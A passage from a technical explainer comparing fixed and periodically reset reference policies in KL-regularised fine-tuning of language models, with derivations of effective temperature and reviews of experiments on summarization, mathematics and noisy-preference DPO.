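The average reward in this loss replaces the exact normalising term, β · log Z. Huang and colleagues show that this substitution adds an extra penalty on the distance from the last policy, so even perfect training falls short of the exponential target. The shortfall is larger at low β. Suppose two answers are equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. Minimising the loss exactly at β = 1 changes their log-odds by 0.91 instead of 1. At β = 0.1, it changes them by 5.7 instead of 10. The prior still moves every round, but the policy moves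 less far than the β/k rule implies.

Kimi K2's training also includes a loss on hand-selected examples, which the report describes as protection against forgetting. This loss can slow the drift, but it pulls the model towards the chosen examples rather than the base policy's full distribution.

BOND, developed by Sessa and colleagues, trains a policy towards the best-of-n distribution of an anchor policy. The anchor starts as the base policy and then follows the trained policy. In the practical version, it is a moving average of the trained policy's weights. As the earlier calculation for moving averages showed, a slow anchor delays the prior's movement but doesn't stop it.

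### Occasional resets

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) studies very long reinforcement-learning runs. Its method only occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, and resets the optimizer when it does. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this is because with a fixed reference, the penalty eventually dominates the objective and training stalls after a few hundred steps.

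The gradient formula in the survey shows what a reset does. For each token, the penalty contributes

β · (reference probability / current probability − 1)

Just after a reset, the policy and the reference assign equal probabilities, so the contribution is zero. It grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference. The method therefore has a fixed target between resets, and each reset begins a new round.

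*Scaling Up RL* (2025), also on prolonged training, describes two situations that led to resets. In one, the score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply when a run continued with the same settings. In the other, progress levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference suddenly rose.

The number of resets gives only a rough bound on the effective temperature. A run with three resets has four successive references. If β is constant, the rewards are unscaled and the run reaches every target exactly, its final effective temperature is β/4. If it stops short of some targets, the effective temperature is higher. Rescaling the rewards, as GRPO does, also changes the calculation.

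Huang and colleagues also count DeepSeek's published training procedures among those that periodically reset the reference. DeepSeek introduced GRPO, so Mroueh's fixed point describes only the version of GRPO with a constant reference. Huang and colleagues place some versions of two methods from 2026, OAPL and KARL, in the moving-reference group. Both use a squared loss like Kimi's, but only some versions update the policy in the log-ratio, so the method's name alone isn't enough to identify the prior here either.

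### Runs without a KL term

Some developers drop the KL term. Huang and colleagues cite three examples from 2025, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and the training of the Olmo models. According to the survey, such methods rely on clipping, sample selection and reward rescaling to keep training stable.

These runs have no fixed target apart from the highest reward. Each update starts from the latest policy, and nothing pulls the model back towards the base policy, so these runs belong with the moving priors. They don't follow the exponential rule, though, because a policy gradient also depends on each answer's current probability, as shown earlier. The β/k rule doesn't apply, and there is no β from which to calculate an effective temperature. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the rewards.

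Clipping compares the policy only with the one that generated the current batch, so it doesn't replace the missing anchor. With a clipping range of 20 per cent, for example, a token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 in each of 50 updates, or about 9,100 in total. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that clipping alone doesn't give the same control as KL regularisation, which defines the target.

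Many runs with a KL term take only a few steps per batch. Huang and colleagues report that one to four gradient steps are common before sampling again. If such a run uses the latest policy as its reference, it has a moving prior, but each round may move the policy only a small part of the way to that round's target.

### ReST and ReST-EM

The self-training methods ReST and ReST-EM have neither a KL penalty nor a log-ratio, so their prior is the policy that generates the samples, which in both methods is the latest policy. ReST continues training the model from the previous round and adds human-written examples to the training set. These examples keep the probabilities of the answers they contain from falling below a minimum, as in the earlier analysis of mixed data.

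In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues leave out the human-written answers and fine-tune the original base model in every round instead of the latest one. STaR also restarts from the base model. In both methods the training answers still come from the latest policy, so restarting does not by itself bring back the base prior. If training fits the filtered answers exactly, the result is the latest policy's distribution after filtering, whatever the starting weights.

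The restart does matter when training is incomplete. Suppose each round covers a share c of the change in log-odds between its starting model and its target. With exponential weights and no restart, the inverse effective temperature λ rises by c/β each round without limit. With a restart, the round starts from zero and aims at λ + 1/β, so it reaches

λ′ = c · (λ + 1/β)

With a restart, λ levels off at c/((1 − c) · β). At β = 1 and c = 0.9, it is 3.7 after five rounds and 5.9 after ten, and it approaches 9. Without the restart, it is 4.5 after five rounds and 9 after ten, and it keeps rising. If c is only 0.5, the limit with a restart is 1, the same as a single exact round. Restarting thus creates a partial anchor, which is stronger when the fit is weaker. Singh and colleagues stop each round's fine-tuning when the reward on a validation set stops improving, so some shortfall of this kind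 is likely. The formula doesn't apply directly to their exact pass/fail filter, because its target removes wrong answers completely.

The restart also limits side effects on tasks outside the training problems. Each round of fine-tuning can cause such effects, and they can build up in the weights if training continues from the last model. After a restart, only the latest round's fine-tuning has changed the weights, although the data may still reflect habits the model learned in earlier rounds.

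An experiment by Singh and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared the two starting points by training a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on programming problems from the APPS dataset. The results on APPS were similar, but restarting from the base model did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems they didn't train on. Both methods sampled from the latest policy, so the advantage can't come from sampling the base policy again.

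As shown earlier, an exact filter changes nothing after the first round, but ReST-EM's sampling temperature can keep changing the policy. Singh and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7, about 1.43, before rescaling. This makes likely tokens more likely. If a single token decides between C and D, their ratio rises from 4 to 1 under the base policy to about 7 to 1 in the first samples. If each round of training fits its samples exactly, the ratio reaches 57 to 1 after three rounds, even though both answers always pass the filter. Classifying a self-training method therefore requires knowing its sampling settings as well as its reward rule.

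### The methods compared

| Method | Source of the answers | Policy in the penalty or log-ratio | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Latest policy | Base policy | Fixed |
| DPO | Stored pairs | Base policy | Fixed |
| Online DPO | Latest policy | Base policy | Fixed |
| SPO, A*-PO | Varies | Base policy | Fixed |
| GRPO, constant reference | Latest policy | Base policy | Fixed, but the rescaled reward changes between rounds |
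| Iterative DPO | Recent policies | Base or latest policy | Fixed or moving |
| On-policy REBEL | Latest policy | Latest policy | Moving |
| Kimi k1.5 and K2 | Latest policy | Latest policy | Moving |
| BOND | Anchor for best-of-n | Anchor that follows the policy | Moving, possibly with a delay |
| ProRL, DeepSeek recipes with resets | Latest policy | Saved copy, replaced at resets | Moves at each reset |
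| Policy gradients without a KL term | Latest policy | None | Moving, with no set temperature |
| ReST | Latest policy and human examples | None | Moving, with a floor |
| ReST-EM, STaR | Latest policy | None | Moving, but an exact filter alone finishes in one round |

In the table, "latest policy" means the policy at the start of the current round. Training may take several steps before the developer updates it.

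### Measuring the prior from log-probabilities

The formulas also suggest a way to examine a run whose settings are unclear or whose rounds are incomplete. For every rule that reweights the base policy exponentially, the current policy satisfies

log(πₖ(y)/π₀(y)) = λ · r(y) − log Zₖ

For one prompt, the log-ratio plotted against reward is a straight line. Its slope is λ, the inverse effective temperature, and its intercept is the same for all answers. In the running example, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80 after one round, which gives a slope of 1. After five rounds, they are −5.46, −0.46 and 4.54, which gives a slope of 5.

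A developer could therefore take a set of prompts with several scored answers each, calculate every answer's log-probability under the base policy and under saved copies of the trained model, and regress the log-ratio on the reward. Each prompt needs its own intercept because Zₖ differs between prompts. The calculation needs no further training. Prompts whose answers all have the same reward do not affect the slope estimate.

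Huang and colleagues use a related comparison in their theory. They subtract the averages from the log-ratios and rewards and measure how closely the two agree. Their log-ratios, however, have the latest reference in the denominator, so the comparison measures how accurate a single round is. Keeping the base policy in the denominator measures the total change since the start of training.

The rules predict different slopes after k exact rounds:

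| Rule | Slope | As rounds continue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 1/β | Stays constant |
| Moving prior | k/β | Rises without limit |
| Two penalties, share a on the base policy | (1 − (1 − a)ᵏ)/(aβ) | Levels off at 1/(aβ) |
| Moving-average reference with memory η | (1 + (k − 1)(1 − η))/β | Rises without limit |
| GRPO with a constant reference | 1/(β · √(p(1 − p) + ε)) | Settles when the success rate p settles |

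In the last row, p is the success rate before the round. In the earlier GRPO example, the slopes over the first four rounds are 3.3, 2.3, 2.0 and 2.0, so a constant reference can produce a slope that changes for a few rounds before it levels off.

According to the formulas, a slope that keeps growing with the number of rounds indicates a moving prior, and a plateau indicates a fixed one. This is not an established test, and incomplete training can produce either pattern for other reasons. With a fixed reference, the slope also rises as it approaches its target. At β = 0.001, the target slope is 1,000, so a slope that has risen to 30 could come from either rule. With a moving prior, the slope can level off because the learning rate has fallen or the batches no longer contain useful differences in reward.

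Comparing the slope with 1/β gives stronger evidence when β is known and the rewards are unscaled. A slope well above 1/β is too steep for the fixed target, so it suggests either a moving prior or a training error that increases with the reward. Measuring the slope at several points in the run can help separate these explanations, particularly if it jumps after known reference resets.

The choice of answers can distort the result when the log-ratios don't lie exactly on a line. Suppose that, among the base policy's answers, deviations from the line are independent of reward and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. Answers sampled from the current policy will then lie 9 units higher on average, because that policy gives more probability to answers with positive deviations. If most of the high-reward answers in the test set come from the current policy and most of the low-reward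 ones from the base policy, the estimated slope will be too steep. The developer can avoid this by taking all answers from one source or by fitting a separate intercept for each source on each prompt.

Long answers also make the slope harder to estimate, because small changes to many tokens add up. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 20, the rewards within each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test uses 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. If the deviations are independent, the slope has a standard error of about 0.35, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 5, but not from 1.5. More answers would reduce this error but would not remove bias. If training makes all short answers more likely and short answers also tend to score higher, the slope will include part of that preference. Adding answer length to the regression would help show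 how much.

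## Experiments that compare fixed and reset references

If every round were exact, fixed and moving priors would differ only in effective temperature. Experiments with real models are therefore most informative when the effective temperatures match but the scores still differ. A few papers report differences between the two rules, but the better rule varies from paper to paper, and only some of the experiments match the temperatures.

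### Summarization with a gold reward model

The most detailed comparison is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues. Their main task is summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model replaces the human raters and labels about 278,000 pairs of summaries. A proxy reward model, which starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, learns from these labels. The policy then trains on the proxy's rewards, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation and takes one gradient step per batch. In the reset runs, the current policy becomes the new reference every 200 steps.

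The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary. Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are families of open models.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
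| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resetting the reference adds about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. The smaller Pythia model with resets scores higher than the larger one without them.

The gains from resetting the reference probably don't come from a badly chosen β in the fixed runs. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried six values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and five from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. If each round is solved exactly, five rounds with resets give effective temperatures of 0.04 to 0.08, so the two methods could have nearly the same targets.

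### A direct test of the β/k rule

A more direct test compared Pythia 1B trained with resets at β = 0.3 and with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The formula predicts that the two targets coincide after five rounds. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

Step 1,200 is the end of the sixth 200-step round, not the fifth, so the effective temperature there is 0.05, not 0.06. If rewards were normally distributed, the extra round would increase the gain in proxy reward by a fifth, so the agreement at step 1,200 only roughly confirms the formula. The extra round doesn't explain the difference in gold reward, though, because none of the lower values of β tested with a fixed reference matched the resets.

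The two runs earned different gold rewards, so at least one of them must have missed the target policy. Their similar proxy rewards don't rule this out, because many policies can have the same average reward. The KL divergence from the base policy could show which run was closer. By the shortfall formula for the fixed target, if two policies have the same average proxy reward, the one with the smaller divergence from the base policy is closer to the target by the difference between the two divergences.

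Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the base policy as the reference and lowering the temperature to β/i in round i, the schedule mentioned earlier that matches the targets of resets. It did better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

We can work out what separates these two methods. As shown earlier, inexact rounds add a sum of fitting errors, E(y), to the log-probabilities that the β/k rule predicts. After i rounds, the objective for the next round with a reset reference is therefore, up to a constant,

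(i + 1) · [average reward − β/(i + 1) · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + β · average of E

The expression in square brackets is the objective of the β/i schedule. Resets multiply it by i + 1 and treat the accumulated errors as an extra reward. The main difference is probably the treatment of errors, because the Adam optimizer used in these runs largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Under the schedule, the objective pushes each round to correct earlier departures from the formula, while with resets each round builds on them.

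Ackermann and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that the reset penalty keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round, and that the schedule doesn't. But this only helps if the earlier departures happened to favour answers with a high gold reward. In another experiment they could just as well favour bad answers, and resets would preserve those too.

### The flat-optimum explanation

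Their explanation for why the departures were helpful is that long rounds lead to flatter optima. An optimum is flat if small changes to the model's parameters barely reduce the reward. The argument has three steps:

1. Gradient-based training tends to drift towards flat optima late in a round, after the reward has stopped rising.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely gives two similar answers with very different proxy rewards.
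3. If similar answers have similar true values, such pairs are mistakes by the proxy, so a policy that avoids them stays where the proxy is accurate.

They prove a bound for the third step. Call two answers similar if the distance between them is at most δ, and suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's answers are similar but differ by more than K in proxy reward, where K is larger than Lδ. The proxy's average log-loss in predicting preferences between the policy's answers then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

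2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ is the logistic function. For example, if similar answers differ by at most 1 in true reward, and a tenth of all pairs are similar but differ by more than 3 in proxy reward, the excess loss is at least 0.01.

Measurements during a Pythia 1B run fit the argument. After each reset, the gradient became larger and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. Sharpness, measured as the largest loss of reward under 32 random changes to the parameters, also fell, as did the proxy's error on the policy's current answers, judged by the gold model. All three could fall because training settles down late in a round, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that flatness makes the proxy more accurate.

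A stronger test is to make the optimum flatter on purpose. Ackermann and colleagues did this with gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, and they used no KL penalty. In the runs described earlier, where a small language model graded answers to school mathematics questions, this raised accuracy to 67.8 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent with an ordinary KL penalty. This is good evidence that gradient regularization can protect against a faulty reward, but weaker evidence that resets work for the same reason.

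The theory also has gaps, which the paper acknowledges. The proof assumes that answers are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a normal distribution over them. But text has no obvious measure of distance, and a tiny edit can make a correct answer wrong. The argument covers only sharp errors. If a proxy overrated every long answer by the same amount, the policy could settle in a region that was flat and wrong.

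Coverage collapse, the loss of good answers during training with a fixed reference, doesn't seem to be the main cause. It would give the fixed run a lower proxy reward than the reset run, but the two runs differed mostly in gold reward.

In Pythia 1B runs of 1,500 steps, more steps between resets also generally gave a higher gold reward at a given distance from the base policy. The longest interval, 400 steps, took too much compute for regular use, so 200 became the default. In Huang and colleagues' small exact-gradient example, by contrast, resetting every 10 steps was fastest. But Huang and colleagues measured how quickly training raised a correct reward, while Ackermann and colleagues measured how well a policy trained on an imperfect reward scored on a better one. The best interval may well depend on which of these a developer cares about.

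### Weaker results on general instructions and with DPO

The advantage of resets nearly disappears in the same paper's experiments on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final answers against reference responses. The table shows the win rates for three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with β tuned for each method and size.

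| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets do slightly better than the fixed reference at the smallest size and worse at the other two. The 1.5B figures come from one of three complete repetitions, each with its own supervised model and reward model. The win rates in the three repetitions were 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 per cent with a fixed reference, and 22.3, 27.1 and 42.4 per cent with resets. The averages are almost the same, at 30.4 and 30.6 per cent.

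In the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model, resets beat even gradient regularization (40.2 per cent). This result fits slightly poorly with the flat-optimum explanation, because if resets work by steering the policy away from the reward model's mistakes, they should help most when it makes many. Three repetitions are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that resets need a fairly good reward model.

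Resets also had little effect on DPO in the summarization experiments, changing the win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no explicit reward model and therefore no sharp peaks for a policy to exploit. A simpler explanation may be that β was already well chosen and training came close to its targets, in which case resets should make hardly any difference under the β/k rule.

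### Updated references in mathematics

Xiong and colleagues found a clearer advantage for updated references in mathematics. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, an open model from Google, to solve problems by writing and running code. Each of three rounds used a different third of 60,000 prompts, with 30 attempts per prompt. Each DPO pair had one attempt with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer.

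| Reference | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed, three rounds | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Updated, one round | 0.1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Updated, three rounds | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Updated, three rounds | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Updated, three rounds | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

At β = 0.1, updating the reference raises the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 3.2 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The test sets have 1,319 and 5,000 problems, so the scores have sampling errors of about 1.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. The choice of test problems is therefore unlikely to explain both gains.

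Xiong and colleagues suspect that the updated reference performs better because it lets the policy increase its reward without a lasting penalty, which is safe when the reward is as accurate as a check of the final answer. But they didn't try the fixed reference at a lower β. Three exact rounds at β = 0.1 correspond to a fixed reference at β = 0.033, so their comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from moving the reference or from the lower effective temperature.

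Other rows of the table suggest that temperature doesn't fully explain the scores. Three exact rounds at β = 0.5 would have an effective temperature of 0.17, which should leave the model closer to its starting point than a fixed reference at 0.1 would. Yet the β = 0.5 run scored higher on both tests. The fixed-reference run also ended below the first-round score, although the fixed and reset versions are identical in that round. Since DPO on pairs that always prefer the right answer has no finite target, these scores probably depend more on how training proceeded and when it stopped than on the endpoint given by the formulas.

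The lowest temperature, 0.01, gave the largest improvement in the first round and smaller gains afterwards. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, which left later rounds with less useful data. A similar problem appeared when they drew every attempt from the latest model instead of taking a third from the previous model. Accuracy on MATH then stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5 per cent instead of 51.2.

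Even in the successful runs, training mostly improved reliability. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained models solved about as many problems as the supervised model they started from, as one would expect from reweighting.

### Long runs and moving averages

ProRL, the long-training method described earlier, resets its reference because the KL penalty would otherwise stall progress. Ackermann and colleagues point out that if this were the main problem, a smaller β would solve it, and in their summarization runs neither a smaller constant β nor the β/i schedule did as well as resets. Their result may not carry over to ProRL, which trains on reasoning tasks for much longer. ProRL's progress after resets doesn't show whether the new reference helped, because the method restarts the optimizer at the same time, and that alone could get a stalled run improving again.

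Zhang and Ba compared a fixed reference with one that is a moving average of the policy. With their method, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8 per cent with ordinary GRPO. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 50.3 to 52.8 per cent. They credit the moving average for the gains, but the method also calculates the KL penalty more precisely, using exact values for the most likely tokens and sampling only for the rest.

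Their experiments on answering questions with a search engine separate the two changes. The figures are averages over seven datasets for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2% |
| Moving-average reference | 34.8% |
| Moving-average reference and new KL calculation | 36.4–42.5% |

The moving average alone improved the results on all seven datasets, although on one by only 0.3 points. In the best version, the new KL calculation added a further gain about twice as large. The range in the last row reflects different versions of that calculation. Zhang and Ba also found that a moving average beat a fixed reference when both used the new calculation.

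The reference in these runs moved slowly. At the recommended setting, it updates every 10 steps and keeps 99 per cent of its weights each time, so after 1,000 steps the original model still contributes 37 per cent. The KL penalty was also very small, at β = 0.001. At that value, even a fixed target would allow very large changes in probability, so the benefit more likely comes from steadier training than from a better target. Zhang and Ba report that training without any KL penalty tended to collapse.

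### Iterative DPO with noisy preferences

An updated reference can also make a model worse. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, using the latest policy as the reference each time. After each round, a reward model labelled new pairs of answers, and Fu and Xue deliberately reversed some of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answers to the supervised model's.

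| Reversed labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With clean labels, the model improved in every round, but when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, it peaked in the second round and then declined. On prompts from a different dataset, the drop was larger, from 57.4 to 51.1 per cent.

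The last row shows what we would expect with a moving prior. When 70 per cent of labels are wrong, they favour the worse answer on average, and each round repeats the mistake. The decline at 10 per cent is harder to explain. Random reversals at that rate shrink the apparent difference between two answers but don't change which one wins on average. If people prefer one answer 90 per cent of the time, the labels will still favour it 82 per cent of the time. Exact training on unlimited data would therefore keep moving the model in the right direction. The decline probably comes from fitting individual wrong labels in a limited dataset, with each round adding to the errors of the one before.

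Fu and Xue reduced the problem by using an average of all the policies so far as the reference. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, a simple average raised the third-round win rate from 59.7 to 63.7 per cent, and an average with learned weights raised it to 68.4. rDPO, which corrects the loss for the share of wrong labels, reached 65.9 per cent. The learned weights also helped with clean labels (70.8 per cent against 63.9). No run kept the supervised model as the reference in all three rounds, so the experiment shows that training with an updated reference can overoptimise, but not that a fixed reference would have prevented this.

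*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) does make this comparison, but for a different outcome: whether repeated DPO strengthens a personality trait, such as misanthropy, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trait grew stronger over the cycles when each cycle used the previous model as both its starting point and its reference, but not when each used the initial model for both. Since the starting point and the reference changed together, either could be responsible. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues described earlier, the starting point alone seemed to make a large difference.

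### Why the results differ

Reward quality explains much of the pattern. Updated references did well when a gold model labelled a large set of summaries, when mathematics solutions were graded by their final answers, and when DPO labels were clean. They did poorly with noisy labels and with the less accurate AlpacaFarm reward models. This fits the theory, since every round applies the same reward again, including its errors. Qwen 1.5B is an exception, because resets gave it no benefit in summarization even though its reward came from the same gold labels as for the other models.

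The number of rounds matters less than how far the policy moves in them, which also depends on β. Three rounds were enough for a clear gain in mathematics and for a decline with noisy preferences. The table compares the temperatures available to the two rules in each experiment, assuming exact rounds.

| Experiment | Fixed β | β with updates | Complete rounds | Effective temperature with updates |
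|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 0.03–0.08 | 0.2–0.4 | 5 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 0.04–0.10 | 0.25–0.4 | 5 | 0.05–0.08 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 0.03–0.15 | 0.3–0.5 | up to 5 | 0.06–0.10 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.2–0.4 | up to 2 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 7B | 0.1 | 0.01–0.5 | 3 | 0.003–0.17 |

For the summaries, the table covers only the first 1,000 steps. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 1,000 steps for the 1.5B model and 500 for the 3B model, and some stopped earlier.

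The 3B comparison on AlpacaFarm was somewhat unfair to resets. After only two complete rounds, resets with the lowest β had an effective temperature of 0.10, while the fixed reference could also use 0.05. A third, unfinished round would have closed only part of that gap. The mathematics comparison favored resets, because the reset reference had three settings to choose from and the fixed reference had one.

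The summarization runs with Pythia come closest to a fair test, and in them reset references outperformed fixed ones by 8 and 16 points. This is the best evidence so far that the two methods can produce different models at the same effective temperature, but it comes from one research group, one task and models of at most 2.8 billion parameters.
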